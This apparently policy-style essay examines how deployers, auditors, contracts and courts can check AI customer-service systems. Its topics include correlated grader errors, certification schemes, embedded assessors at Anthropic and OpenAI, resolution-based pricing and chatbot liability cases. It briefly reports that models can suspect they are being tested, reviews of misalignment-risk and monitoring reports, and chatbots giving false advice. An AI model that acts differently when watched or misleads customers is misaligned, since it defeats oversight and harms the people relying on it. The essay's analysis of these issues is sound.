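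Earlier research supports this. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that models' mistakes became more alike as the models became more capable. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) also found more similar errors among accurate models, and among models from the same developer. That suggests choosing a grader from another company, but in the newer study models from different companies shared about as many errors as models from the same one. A grader from a different developer may still help because models tend to favour their own writing, as *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026) notes in a review of earlier work.

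Rao and Callison-Burch tested Jev, a cheap grading model that gives a probability for each possible verdict but no explanation. On the errors Jev was most confident about, language models repeated its wrong verdict 96 per cent of the time, compared with the expected rate of about 50 per cent if their errors had been independent. More expensive models from the same companies repeated these errors too. Sending only the uncertain cases to a better model therefore saved money but hardly improved accuracy.

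On the seven sets of texts that people had mostly scored on a scale, the AI graders also agreed with one another more than with the people. This does not prove the graders wrong. Rao and Callison-Burch point out that the people may have followed unwritten conventions, such as rarely giving low marks. In one set, though, the language models matched the human score for only 39 to 55 per cent of verdicts, while a rule that ignored the text would have matched 60 per cent.

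These studies compare graders with other graders, not with the assistant whose work they check. But an assistant and its grader are often similar models reading the same ambiguous policy, so they will probably sometimes misread it in the same way.

### When the human scorer does not know either

Human experts are the usual standard for judging AI graders, but they often disagree. In *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026), three trained examiners marked the same 15 answers from the Thai bar examination. Their agreement was 0.36 on a scale where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Agreement among three leading AI models was 0.77, largely because they all followed the reading of the rules that two of the three examiners preferred. None of the 26 models tested reproduced the third examiner's reading on the disputed answers. The AI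 panel's higher agreement does not show which reading is right, even though it makes the panel look more reliable.

*The Alien Space of Science* (2026) had experts compare pairs of AI-written research reports. An AI grader agreed with individual experts more often (68 per cent) than the experts agreed with one another (58 per cent). The test had only 10 pairs and 50 human judgements, so the difference could be due to chance. Either way, because the experts disagreed so often, a grader's agreement with them is weak evidence that it is right.

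The fundraising company avoided this problem because its donors knew whether they had pledged. Calling customers back works less well for advice, because customers who believe a wrong answer will not report it. An insurer would have to ask an experienced claims handler to decide the case from the original documents, preferably without seeing the assistant's answer.

Deployers can also use mystery shopping, which is much cheaper with AI than with human staff. An insurer could write 1,000 claims with known correct decisions, then send them all to its assistant in an afternoon. However, the UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that models can suspect they are being tested. Good results on prepared cases may therefore not carry over to real customers.

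Experts should also check some of the conversations that the AI grader has passed. Suppose it passes 90,000 conversations, and 600 of them contain wrong advice because the grader made the same mistake as the assistant. An expert who picks conversations at random needs to check about 450 for a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one with wrong advice. At half an hour each, that takes 225 hours. A large insurer can easily afford this, but a small firm that bought an assistant to avoid hiring an expert may have nobody who can do it.

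## Certificates, disclosure and outside auditors

A small firm with nobody to review its AI assistant can rely on a certificate, for which one auditor examines the supplier on behalf of all its customers. In principle, a certificate also lets careful suppliers prove that they are careful and charge for that care.

Certification works only if careless suppliers are much less likely to pass the audit than careful ones. Suppose an AI supplier handles a million conversations a year and saves $200,000 by not checking them. Careful suppliers pass the audit 90 per cent of the time and careless ones 20 per cent. Checking raises the chance of a certificate by 70 percentage points, so it pays if the certificate brings in at least $286,000 of extra profit, or about 29 cents per conversation. If a lenient auditor passes 80 per cent of careless suppliers, the certificate has to be worth $2 million. Buyers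 would also have little reason to pay more for it, because nearly every applicant would have one.

An auditor can certify how a supplier works or how good its work is. A process certificate might confirm that somebody reviews a sample of conversations every week, while a results certificate might confirm that fewer than one answer in 100 was wrong. Buyers care about results, but results are harder to measure, and for AI they may change as soon as the supplier updates the model. A review procedure can stay the same after an update, but a supplier can follow it and still employ reviewers who don't recognise a wrong answer.

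### The certificates that outsourcing produced

Outsourcing produced both kinds. In each of the schemes below, the supplier that wants the certificate chooses and pays the auditor.

| Scheme | Who asked for it | What the auditor examines |
|---|---|---|
| COPC standard | Companies that bought call-centre services | A centre's management and its measured results |
| ISO 18295 | Standards bodies, building on a European standard | A centre's processes, and the client's duties towards it |
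| Capability-maturity ratings | The US Department of Defense, which wanted to compare software contractors | How well a firm manages its software projects, on five levels |
| SOC 2 | Business customers and their security staff | Controls over customers' data |

Buyers of call-centre services, Microsoft among them, helped write the COPC standard in the 1990s. It comes closest to certifying results, because a centre has to measure its own work, including errors serious enough to harm a customer, and compare the figures with targets. But COPC Inc., which owns the standard, also sells consulting and training to centres that want to meet it. Most of the evidence that certified centres give better service comes from case studies by the company and its clients, who have little reason to publish failures.

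ISO 18295, a 2017 international standard for customer contact centres, has a separate part for the organisations that hire them. These clients must give the centre the information it needs to do the work. This addresses one plausible cause of bad service, that a contractor's agents may not understand the client's products. The standard largely lets the centre and its client set the targets, so two certified centres may give very different service. There is little independent evidence on whether certification improves service.

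Capability-maturity ratings have better evidence. They run from level 1, for firms that improvise, to level 5, for firms that measure their own processes and use the figures to improve them. By the early 2000s Indian firms held most of the world's level 5 ratings, which helped them win distant clients who could not watch them work. *Effects of Process Maturity on Quality, Cycle Time, and Effort in Software Product Development* (Harter, Krishnan and Slaughter, 2000) studied 30 products that one company developed over 12 years. Products from more mature processes had fewer defects, and the company saved more by avoiding rework than it spent on the extra care.

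That study followed a single company, so it does not show that a client choosing between two contractors should pick the one with the higher rating. A rating also covered only the part of the firm that applied for it, and the firm's own employees often sat on the assessment team.

A SOC 2 report is an accounting firm's opinion on a supplier's controls, under criteria from the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants. A Type 1 report covers the design of the controls on one date, and a Type 2 report also covers whether they worked over a period of months. Every report must cover security, but "processing integrity", which includes whether a system processes data accurately, is optional. A SOC 2 report can therefore reassure an insurer that a vendor controls who reads its policyholders' files, but it is little evidence that the vendor's AI assistant decides claims correctly.

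### Who chooses and pays the auditor

An audit is also a credence good. The people who rely on it usually cannot tell a thorough audit from a quick one, and the firm that pays for the audit may prefer a quick one.

The Indian state of Gujarat required many industrial plants to submit a yearly pollution audit by a private auditor, whom the plant chose and paid. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year experiment that changed these rules for about half of 473 plants. The researchers assigned auditors at random and paid them a flat fee from a common pool. Technical staff returned to the plants to repeat about a fifth of the measurements. In the second year, auditors also earned more if their readings were accurate.

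Under the old rules, auditors reported that 7 per cent of plants exceeded the limit for particulates, but repeat measurements put the true figure at 59 per cent. Auditors tended to report readings just below the limit. Under the new rules, auditors were about 80 per cent less likely to report falsely that a plant complied. Plants cut their emissions by about 0.21 standard deviations on average, and the heaviest polluters cut them most.

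The regulator learned almost nothing from the old audits. Of every 100 plants, 93 got a clean report, and if the seven bad reports were all correct, 52 of those 93 plants were breaking the limit. That is 56 per cent, compared with 59 per cent of all plants. If the 80 per cent fall in false reports applied to particulates too, about 20 per cent of plants with clean reports would be breaking the limit under the new rules.

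Duflo and colleagues introduced the changes as a package, so the experiment cannot show which mattered most. Conditions also favoured auditors, because the state could punish a plant that broke the limit and staff could repeat a measurement with an instrument. No such instrument exists for measuring how often an AI assistant gives bad legal advice.

Competition between auditors can make them more lenient. In New York State, private garages test cars' emissions, and drivers choose the garage. *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013) analysed 28 million tests at more than 11,000 garages. Garages with more competitors passed a larger share of cars, and were more likely to lose the customers whose cars they failed.

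This is an association, and neighbourhoods with many garages may differ in other ways. But the lost customers suggest a simple explanation, that drivers reward garages that pass their cars. *Customer-Driven Misconduct* argues that the problem is greatest where the rules restrict price competition, because garages then have to compete on something else.

A driver taking an emissions test wants to pass and suffers only a tiny part of the harm from dirty air. An AI supplier that buys a certificate is in a similar position, except that its customers may eventually learn which auditors are lenient and stop trusting their certificates. That gives auditors a reason to protect their reputations, but this check works slowly if mistakes take years to surface.

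### Restaurant grades

In 1998 Los Angeles County began requiring restaurants to display a hygiene grade in the window. The county had graded restaurants before, but few diners had seen the grades. Its own inspectors visited each restaurant unannounced two or three times a year, and made about 75,000 inspections in 2003. The share of restaurants with an A rose from 58 per cent at the start to 83 per cent by 2003.

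Jin and Leslie (2003), in *The Effect of Information on Product Quality*, found that inspection scores rose by about 5 per cent and that customers became more sensitive to differences in hygiene. Restaurants with an A gained business. They also found that hospital admissions for food-borne illness fell by about 20 per cent. Diners switching to cleaner restaurants did not fully explain this fall, so the restaurants themselves had apparently become cleaner.

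The hospital result has not held up well. Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader (2019), in *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading*, point out that a very large salmonella outbreak hit Southern California before the grades appeared. Admissions then also fell in neighbouring counties that had not changed their grading. The higher scores and customers' response are better evidence that disclosure worked, though inspectors may also have been generous to restaurants just short of an A.

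The grades probably worked as well as they did because they were hard to avoid. Every restaurant had to take part, the inspector did not work for the restaurant, and diners saw a single letter when choosing where to eat. In Zhang and colleagues' model of AI providers, too few users understood a certificate for it to pay. A letter in the window largely solves that problem.

Inspecting AI services could be cheaper in some respects. Mei and colleagues' test for model substitution costs less than $0.16 in fees, so 75,000 tests would cost about $12,000, plus computing. But that test only identifies the model. Grading the accuracy of an assistant's advice would require experts who know the right answers, and their time would probably be the main expense.

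### Standards for AI

Three schemes for AI resemble the older certificates, with different answers to the problem of models that change.

| Scheme | Who does the assessment | What it covers | What happens when the model changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO 42001 | A certifier that the company chooses and pays | How the company manages AI | The certificate stays valid, with yearly follow-up audits |
| AIUC-1 | An approved auditor that the supplier chooses and pays | An AI agent's safeguards, including technical tests | New tests every quarter |
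| EU conformity assessment | Usually the supplier itself | Legal requirements for high-risk systems | A new assessment after a substantial change |

ISO 42001, published in December 2023, is a standard for how companies manage AI. An auditor checks whether the company identifies risks, assigns responsibility for them and follows its own procedures. A certificate usually lasts three years, during which a supplier that updates its model every two weeks would release about 78 versions. The certificate would cover the supplier's release process but not the quality of any particular version. Accreditation bodies supervise the certifiers, which gives some protection against lenient audits, but the company still chooses its certifier, as New York drivers choose the garage that inspects their cars.

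AIUC-1, which the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company introduced in 2025, applies to AI agents and includes tests of the product, such as attempts to make it leak data or invent answers. That makes it more useful than ISO 42001 to a deployer who wants to know how a product behaves. The company also arranges insurance for AI agents, so it may have money at stake when a certified agent fails. If a supplier released 26 versions in a year, quarterly tests would examine only four of them. The tests would still find a lasting fault within three months, provided they could detect it.

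Under the EU's AI Act, a supplier must complete a conformity assessment before selling a high-risk system. For most uses the law lists, such as hiring and credit scoring, the supplier assesses itself and signs a declaration. Some biometric systems need an outside body, and AI in products such as medical devices goes through the outside checks that already apply to those products. These duties were to start in August 2026, but EU lawmakers agreed that year to postpone them to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

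Self-assessment protects a buyer less than even the old audits in Gujarat, which at least involved a second company. It does create a written record, and a false declaration can bring a fine, so its value depends on whether regulators read the records and repeat some of the tests. The law also covers a limited list of systems, which includes those that price life and health insurance but probably not a customer-service assistant that answers questions about refunds.

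Under the Act, a substantial modification to an AI system requires a new assessment. For systems that continue to learn, changes that the supplier planned and documented beforehand do not count as substantial. This rule is sensible for small updates but harder to apply along a chain of suppliers, because a vendor may not know that the company hosting its model has changed it.

### Outside assessors at Anthropic and OpenAI

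The largest AI developers have begun to let outside assessors into their offices. Previously, outside tests usually covered the final version of a model shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that this is too late, because some serious incidents arise much earlier in development. It also argues that many risks depend on how a company monitors and controls its models.

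On 18 September 2026, Anthropic announced that the consultancy Accenture would work inside Anthropic to evaluate its models and test their safeguards. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) states that each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years to build up such work. It also acknowledges that no standards yet exist for what these assessors should see or how they should report. In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced similar access for METR, a non-profit that evaluates advanced AI models. OpenAI followed on 16 November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which named METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire.

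| Assessor | Who pays | What it can see | What the company can withhold from the public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accenture at Anthropic | Anthropic | About as much as an employee | No settled rules |
| METR at Anthropic | METR took no payment for its first assessment, but got free use of Anthropic's models | About as much as an employee | Sensitive details, but Anthropic cannot veto a report |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Transluce takes no payment, and OpenAI covers computing costs | A handful of models, selected tests and records of past training | Non-public information and all results on models used only inside OpenAI |

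Accenture's position is closest to the arrangement that failed in Gujarat, because the company under review chose it and pays it. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Accenture is also the largest corporate user of Anthropic's coding product. Anthropic says that pooled or government funding would be better but is not yet available. Even if Anthropic's whole $1 billion went to Accenture, it would be about 0.3 per cent of Accenture's yearly revenue of roughly $70 billion, though the unit that does the work may depend on the money much more.

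METR and Transluce avoid the problem of fees, but they still need the company's permission for access. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* explains that OpenAI must approve Transluce's staff and decides on requests for more access. Transluce can publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused. It can also appeal to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which will receive the unredacted report. The pilot lasts six weeks from early December 2026, and Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's.

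That falls short of the "employee level" access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, praises the choice of assessors but makes the same criticism. He also thinks Goodfire's part of the programme looks much like contract work, because its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers.

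Apollo Research is sending six assessors to OpenAI for four months. They cannot publish what employees tell them unless OpenAI formally confirms it or they can establish it independently, but they may say when OpenAI has declined to confirm something. OpenAI may ask them to redact confidential evidence, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) treats the right to explain these limits as essential to the agreement.

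These rights reduce the harm from redaction because a reader who learns that evidence is missing can trust the conclusion less. The reader still cannot judge whether the evidence supported the conclusion.

METR will also work at OpenAI, starting with the company's largest run to date of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by trial and error. In a statement that Mowshowitz quotes, OpenAI says METR will look for bad behaviour, including failures that the company's own tests and monitors may have missed. METR can set its own priorities within the agreed access. The two have also preliminarily agreed on another assessment of OpenAI's monitoring, after a recent stress test. Customers could not examine a training run or internal monitoring from outside.

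### What METR could and could not conclude

METR's October 2026 review of an Anthropic risk report shows what an auditor can establish from a company's own documents. Anthropic had concluded that, as of July, there was a low risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models, meaning models that pursue aims their developer did not intend. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) based *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* only on the internal version of that report, without the broader access that Anthropic announced the same month.

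The reviewers' best guess was that Anthropic was right that the risk was low, mainly because the models' abilities were limited and much less because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Some examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version made them think its monitoring was weaker than outsiders would suppose.

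Jurkovic and colleagues could therefore test whether Anthropic's evidence supported its conclusion, and could tell the public that they had seen worse evidence than the public had, but they could not establish that the models were safe. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review and did neither. The reviewers made small changes after Anthropic's comments but kept all their conclusions.

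METR does not seem to have lost access because of its critical findings. In May, a review by METR (2026) agreed with another of Anthropic's conclusions but found the evidence for it inadequate. Anthropic had asked its staff about their use of a model and counted a missing answer as a "no". METR added that it would probably have disagreed with the conclusion if it had relied on the report alone. By August, METR staff were working inside the company. A New York garage this strict would have lost customers, so Anthropic was apparently not just looking for leniency. It may also have wanted a critic whose approval others would take seriously.

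Wider access brought more redaction. From August to October, the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR employees studied how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. They held about 15 interviews and took no payment, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR could publish its main conclusions about risk, but its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said the redactions removed information that could help its competitors.

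That reason may be honest, and it would apply to many audits of AI companies. In Gujarat a second team could repeat the auditor's measurement, but nobody outside Anthropic can repeat METR's assessment from the published version. No outside body assigns another team at random to redo part of it, either.

The results also age quickly. On 5 November, METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that catastrophic risks from the models of 15 July had been low, but thought the models might already have crossed one of Anthropic's early-warning thresholds. A warning that arrives 16 weeks later is of limited use if the company has moved on to newer models. Assessing the company at regular intervals, instead of each model at its release, would partly solve this. METR piloted this approach with four developers for its *Frontier Risk Report (February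 to March 2026)*.

More fundamentally, auditors have little to audit against. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that AI companies do not make standardised safety claims that an auditor could clearly confirm or refute. Nor are there settled methods for measuring whether a model might try to undermine human control. If she is right, an auditor's conclusion is an expert opinion, and two good auditors could reasonably disagree.

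Her objection applies much less to ordinary AI services. An auditor could confirm facts that a vendor knows and its customers do not, such as whether people reviewed 5 per cent of last month's conversations, whether those reviewers were qualified and whether the vendor tested each new version before release. But METR and the other assessors look for catastrophic risks, so their reports will not help an insurer decide whether its claims assistant reads policies correctly.

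### Telling customers who is answering

Lawmakers have so far concentrated on the simpler question of whether the customer is talking to a machine. Since 2 August 2026, EU law has required suppliers to design AI systems that deal directly with people so that those people know they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious. Since 2019, California has prohibited companies from using a bot to mislead customers about its artificial identity in order to sell them something. Utah requires many businesses to say that they are using AI if a customer asks. The Keep Call Centers in America Act, a bill introduced in the US Senate in 2025, would require call centres to tell customers when they are using AI or when an agent is abroad. Customers could then ask for an agent in the United States.

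Such a notice, like a restaurant's grade, is easy to understand and appears at the right moment, but unlike the grade, it does not distinguish good services from bad ones. A supplier that reviews every answer would display the same notice as one that reviews none, so neither would gain by checking more.

Disclosing that a system is AI may even discourage customers from using a good one. Luo, Tong and colleagues (2019), in *Machines vs. Humans*, studied sales calls to more than 6,200 customers of a financial company. Chatbots that did not disclose that they were bots sold as much as skilled employees and four times as much as inexperienced ones. When the chatbot identified itself at the start, purchases fell by almost 80 per cent. The bot was otherwise the same, so customers were reacting to the label. The effect may be weaker now that people are more used to AI, and customers may be right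 to resist any sales call.

Notices about foreign agents would probably have a similar effect, because customers who prefer their own country already rate these agents lower. The notice would hurt a well-trained agent in Manila as much as a badly trained one.

People still have good reasons to want to know when an AI is answering. A customer who knows may double-check an important answer or ask for a person, which matters most where a fluent reply could pass for an expert's. The right to reach a person also gives her recourse, which a notice alone does not. A more useful notice would include whether anyone reviews the answers and how often the current version was wrong in an independent test. Suppliers could then compete on quality as well as price, as long as somebody checked the figures.

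## Making the seller pay for failure

Auditors try to establish whether a seller checks its work. A contract or a court can instead make the seller pay when the work fails, and leave the seller to decide how much checking is worthwhile. Liability was the most effective safeguard in the laboratory, where software enforced it perfectly. Outside the laboratory, sellers pay only if somebody notices the failure and can prove it.

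### How large the penalty must be

Suppose a supplier saves *s* by not checking, its client catches a skipped check with probability *d*, and the penalty is *P*. Skipping the check gains *s* and costs *dP* on average, so checking pays if

*P* ≥ *s*/*d*.

A supplier that handles 100,000 conversations a year for $1 each can save $20,000 by skipping a 20-cent check on each one. To offset that saving, the penalty must be at least $200,000, twice what the client pays in a year, if the client has a 10 per cent chance of finding out. If the chance is 1 per cent, the penalty must be at least $2 million.

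Most contracts penalise bad results, because clients can see those more easily than skipped checks. But careful suppliers sometimes have bad results too, so *d* becomes the amount by which skimping raises the chance of a penalty. If a careful supplier has a 5 per cent chance of paying and a careless one has a 15 per cent chance, *d* is 10 percentage points and the penalty must again be at least $200,000. The careful supplier then pays an average of $10,000 a year in penalties and has to charge about 10 cents more per conversation to cover them.

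Courts usually award compensation for the harm done, which gives sellers enough reason to prevent failures if every victim claims. The support system described earlier gives 1,000 customers a year bad advice that costs them $50 each, and a $10,000 review would catch half of those errors. If every affected customer claimed, the review would save the firm $25,000 in compensation. If only 2 per cent noticed and claimed, it would save $500, and courts would have to award each claimant $1,000, or 20 times the harm, before the review paid for itself. If nobody noticed, raising the award would not make the review worth buying.

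### Penalties and targets in outsourcing

A call centre's service-level agreement might require it to answer 80 per cent of calls within 20 seconds. If it misses the target, the client gets a discount on that month's fee, called a service credit. Contracts commonly cap these credits at a small part of the fee. If the fee is $100,000 a month and the cap is 10 per cent, a contractor that saves $2,000 a month by reviewing fewer calls risks at most $10,000 in credits. The credits therefore deter it only if the client has at least a 20 per cent chance of catching it each month. The client can also end the contract, which is a more serious threat, but doing so disrupts the client's own service.

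Under some contracts, the client and contractor share any savings instead. If a function used to cost $1 million a year and the contractor runs it for $800,000, they might split the $200,000 equally. This gives the contractor a good reason to find better ways of working, but the contractor earns the same $100,000 if it saves the money by training its agents for less time. The client can make the payment depend on quality, but that brings back the problem of measuring it.

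Contractors can meet many common targets without helping callers.

| Target | How to meet it without better service |
|---|---|
| Calls answered within 20 seconds | Answer new callers first, because anyone who has waited longer already counts as a miss |
| Average call length | Transfer difficult calls, or tell callers to try something and ring back |
| First-call resolution, recorded by agents | Mark doubtful cases as solved |
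| First-call resolution, measured by repeat calls within a week | Make it harder to call back |
| Satisfaction score | Send surveys mainly after calls that went well |

Suppose an agent who needs ten minutes to solve a problem ends the call after four, and the caller rings back for another four. Average call length falls from ten minutes to four, and a contractor paid by the call earns twice as much, though the problem may still be unsolved. A client can track repeat calls to counter this, but repeat calls also fall when callers give up. The fundraising callers who invented pledges were also meeting a target, and their employer discovered the false pledges only because it phoned the donors.

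### Who bears the risk

Contracts also determine who pays when a project costs more than expected. Banerjee and Duflo (2000), in *Reputation Effects and the Limits of Contracting*, collected data on 230 projects by 125 Indian firms that wrote custom software. Such projects can overrun because the firm worked badly or because the client changed its mind, and an outsider often cannot tell which. Under a fixed-price contract, the firm bears the extra cost unless the two sides renegotiate, while under a time-and-materials contract, the client pays for the hours worked.

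Firms with weaker reputations, such as young firms, were more likely to work at a fixed price and bore more of the cost of overruns. Clients apparently trusted established firms to work by the hour without padding the bill. Olken's *Firms/Contracts Lecture 1* presents the study alongside a theory in which new sellers may have to accept a loss to establish a relationship, and contracts change as trust grows. Other differences between old and young firms could explain part of the pattern. For example, experienced firms may also be better at estimating costs.

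The study also found that reputation affected the outcome of renegotiation, so the written contract did not fully settle who paid. A client that values the relationship may never collect a penalty it is owed. Deterrence therefore depends more on what the seller expects to pay than on the figure in the contract.

Evidence from online outsourcing suggests that reputation and contract terms can partly replace each other. Lin, Viswanathan and Agarwal found that a good online reputation helped suppliers win fixed-price contracts but made no significant difference for time-and-materials work. This may be because a buyer who pays by the hour can watch progress and stop early. Certifications did not improve a supplier's chances under either kind of contract.

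If AI services follow the Indian pattern, new vendors will have to accept payment by results while well-known ones charge for usage. That would put the most risk on the companies least able to pay for a large failure.

### Paying an AI by the resolution

Some vendors of AI support agents already charge for each problem the AI solves. This is close to ideal in principle, because a vendor earns nothing when its AI fails, but how well it works depends on how the vendor decides that a problem is solved.

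Intercom charges $0.99 per resolution for its AI agent, Fin. Stripe, which handles Intercom's billing, claims in *Intercom on the evolution of value-based pricing for AI agents like Fin* that customers must confirm that the answer worked before Intercom charges. Intercom's help page, Sher's *Fin AI Agent outcomes*, defines a resolution more broadly. It can be confirmed, as when the customer writes "that helped", or assumed, when she leaves after an answer without asking for more help. Under Fin's separate terms for clients that use another company's help-desk software, 24 hours of silence after an answer counts as a resolution.

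Intercom counts a customer who gives up as resolved, and it confirms in its FAQ that it charges for a frustrated customer who just leaves.

Zendesk, which also sells AI support agents, introduced a stricter definition of a resolution on 18 May 2026. After 72 hours without a follow-up from the customer, a language model assesses whether the conversation resolved the request. If so, Zendesk records a "verified" resolution, which uses up part of the client's paid allowance. If not, it records a "contained" one, which does not.

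| What the customer does | Intercom | Zendesk |
|---|---|---|
| Confirms that the answer helped | Charges | Charges if the language model agrees |
| Gives up without a word | Charges | Charges only if the conversation looks resolved |
| Believes a wrong answer and leaves | Charges | Probably charges, because the conversation looks resolved |
| Asks for a person, who takes over | Does not charge | Does not charge |

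Zendesk used to rely more on silence as evidence that a ticket was resolved. Its 2024 definition counted an automatic reply to a ticket as a resolution if neither the customer nor an agent responded within 72 hours. In May 2024, a client asked on Zendesk's forum page *We are excited to launch AI agents and automated resolutions!* why conversations counted when "the user just left". Zendesk has since acknowledged that definitions of a resolution vary wildly across the market.

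Intercom's rules protect buyers from paying for some failures. Intercom does not charge if Fin detects frustration and passes the customer to a person, or if the customer stops replying after Fin asks a clarifying question. It also cancels the charge if the customer returns to the same conversation for more help, but the page mentions no such refund if the customer phones instead. Another rule is harder to defend: Intercom can count a conversation as resolved when a customer asks for a person but never supplies the further details the system requests.

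Neither definition requires the answer to be correct. Alibaba's customers rated its AI lower than its human agents but didn't contact support again any more often, so a rule that counts silence as success would have missed their dissatisfaction. Zendesk's language model can detect an obviously unhelpful reply, but it may accept a fluent one that misstates the refund policy. Zendesk also earns more when its grader passes more conversations, much as a garage that inspects cars gains customers by passing them.

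Suppose Fin handles 1,000 conversations. It answers 650 correctly and gives 100 customers wrong answers that they believe. Another 50 customers give up, and 200 ask for a person. Intercom charges $0.99 for each of the 800 conversations in which the customer didn't ask for a person, or $792 in total, including $148.50 for the 150 failures. Correcting the 100 wrong answers would earn Intercom nothing extra, and passing those customers to a person would cost it $99. Intercom therefore earns more when Fin answers confidently than when it admits doubt and escalates, although a vendor that favored confident answers too heavily would risk losing clients.

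A client could fix the contract by reviewing a random 1 per cent of the conversations it pays for. The vendor earns $0.99 from each wrong answer, so by the penalty condition it should repay at least $99 for each one the reviewers find. If the reviewers recognise only half of the wrong answers they see, it should repay at least $198. Intercom's clients can do such a review because they can look up which conversations they paid for.

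### Courts and chatbots

A customer has no such contract with her bank's or airline's AI vendor, so she has to rely on the law. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims case, British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal held an airline responsible for its chatbot's advice. Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had died in November 2022, asked the chatbot about bereavement fares. It replied that passengers could apply for the reduced fare after travelling, within 90 days of the ticket's issue, but linked to a page that ruled out claims after travel. Moffatt bought two flights for C$1,630.36 and applied on time, but did not get the refund.

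Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal rejected this argument because the chatbot was part of the airline's website. It found that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and that customers had no reason to check one part of the site against another. It awarded C$650.88 in damages, or C$812.02 with interest and fees.

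The decision leaves open how much checking is enough. The tribunal had no testing to assess because Air Canada gave it no information about the chatbot. The airline also tried to rely on its contract terms but did not supply them, so a company with a well-drafted disclaimer might do better. Hedley (2024), in *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, described it to fellow legal scholars as a low-level decision with a rather superficial analysis.

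In May 2026 a higher court reached a similar conclusion in Germany. DLA Piper's *The emerging common law of chatbots* (2026) describes how the Higher Regional Court of Hamm held a cosmetic medical practice responsible after its chatbot falsely described two of its doctors as specialists in plastic and aesthetic surgery. The practice argued that the chatbot worked autonomously and had learned only from accurate material. But the practice had easily added a filter to stop such answers after the complaint, and the court thought it could have done so before launch. According to CMS's *Verbraucherzentrale Nordrhein-Westfalen e.V.v. Aesthetify GmbH* (2026), the ruling was not final in June and the practice could appeal to the Federal Court of Justice.

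The German case is promising for harm that customers do not notice, because a consumer association brought it and no patient had to show a loss. Such an association can test a chatbot itself by posing as a customer. The practice had to pay only €260 for the association's warning letter, plus the costs of the lawsuit, but it faces a fine of up to €250,000 for each culpable repetition. The threat of that fine is a strong reason to fix a known fault, but a much weaker reason to look for unknown faults before launch.

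German courts have also held companies responsible for false public statements their AI makes about others. In March 2026 the OECD's *German Court Holds Chatbot Operator Liable for AI-Generated False Claims* (2026) reported a Hamburg ruling against the operator of the chatbot Grok, which had falsely claimed that an association received government funding. In May, a Munich court held Google directly liable for untrue statements about companies in its AI-generated search summaries, which the court treated as Google's own content (LG München I, 2026). The association and companies in these cases had good reason to look for false statements about themselves and complain, unlike a customer who trusts bad advice.

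In January 2026, by contrast, China's Hangzhou Internet Court dismissed a user's claim over a chatbot's false answer. The chatbot had given him the wrong address for a university campus and promised him ¥100,000 if the answer proved false. Liang, of the law firm Gowling WLG, explains that Chinese courts treat generative AI as a service, so a claimant must show that the provider was at fault. The promise did not bind the provider, and clear warnings to users counted in its favour. Digital Watch's *Chinese court limits liability for AI hallucinations* adds that the user had not shown any real harm.

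Differences in the facts explain part of the disagreement. Air Canada and the German practice could have checked their chatbots against their own policies and staff records, while a general chatbot can receive questions on almost anything. It seems reasonable to expect more accuracy from a company that answers questions about itself.

### The EU's new product liability rules

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) makes manufacturers liable for harm from defective products, including software, without proof of fault. It applies to products that companies place on the market or put into service from 9 December 2026. Member states must write it into national law. Germany's parliament passed its version in October, according to *Umfassende Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026). As of 4 December, Austria's government had not yet put a bill before parliament, according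 to Januschewsky's *Neue Produkthaftung* (2026).

Several of the rules suit a product that buyers cannot inspect:

- A claimant with a plausible case can ask the court to make the supplier disclose relevant evidence. If the supplier does not, the court presumes that the product was defective.
- The court also presumes a defect or a causal link if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant shows that the defect or link is likely. The supplier can try to rebut this.
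- A supplier remains liable for faults that its later updates introduce, and for failing to supply an update needed for safety.
- A supplier can escape liability if nobody could have discovered the defect, given the state of scientific and technical knowledge.

Under the last rule, a supplier that never tested its system cannot defend itself by truthfully saying that it knew of no serious faults, because the defence depends on what testing could have found.

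However, the directive covers a narrow range of harm. People can claim for death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property that they do not use solely for work, and the loss or corruption of data that they do not use for work at all. They cannot claim for financial loss alone, so the directive would not have helped Moffatt or a tenant with bad advice about a lease. Companies cannot claim for their own losses either. The directive is much better suited to a hospital patient harmed by an AI system, provided she finds out that the system harmed her. The right to compensation generally expires after ten years.

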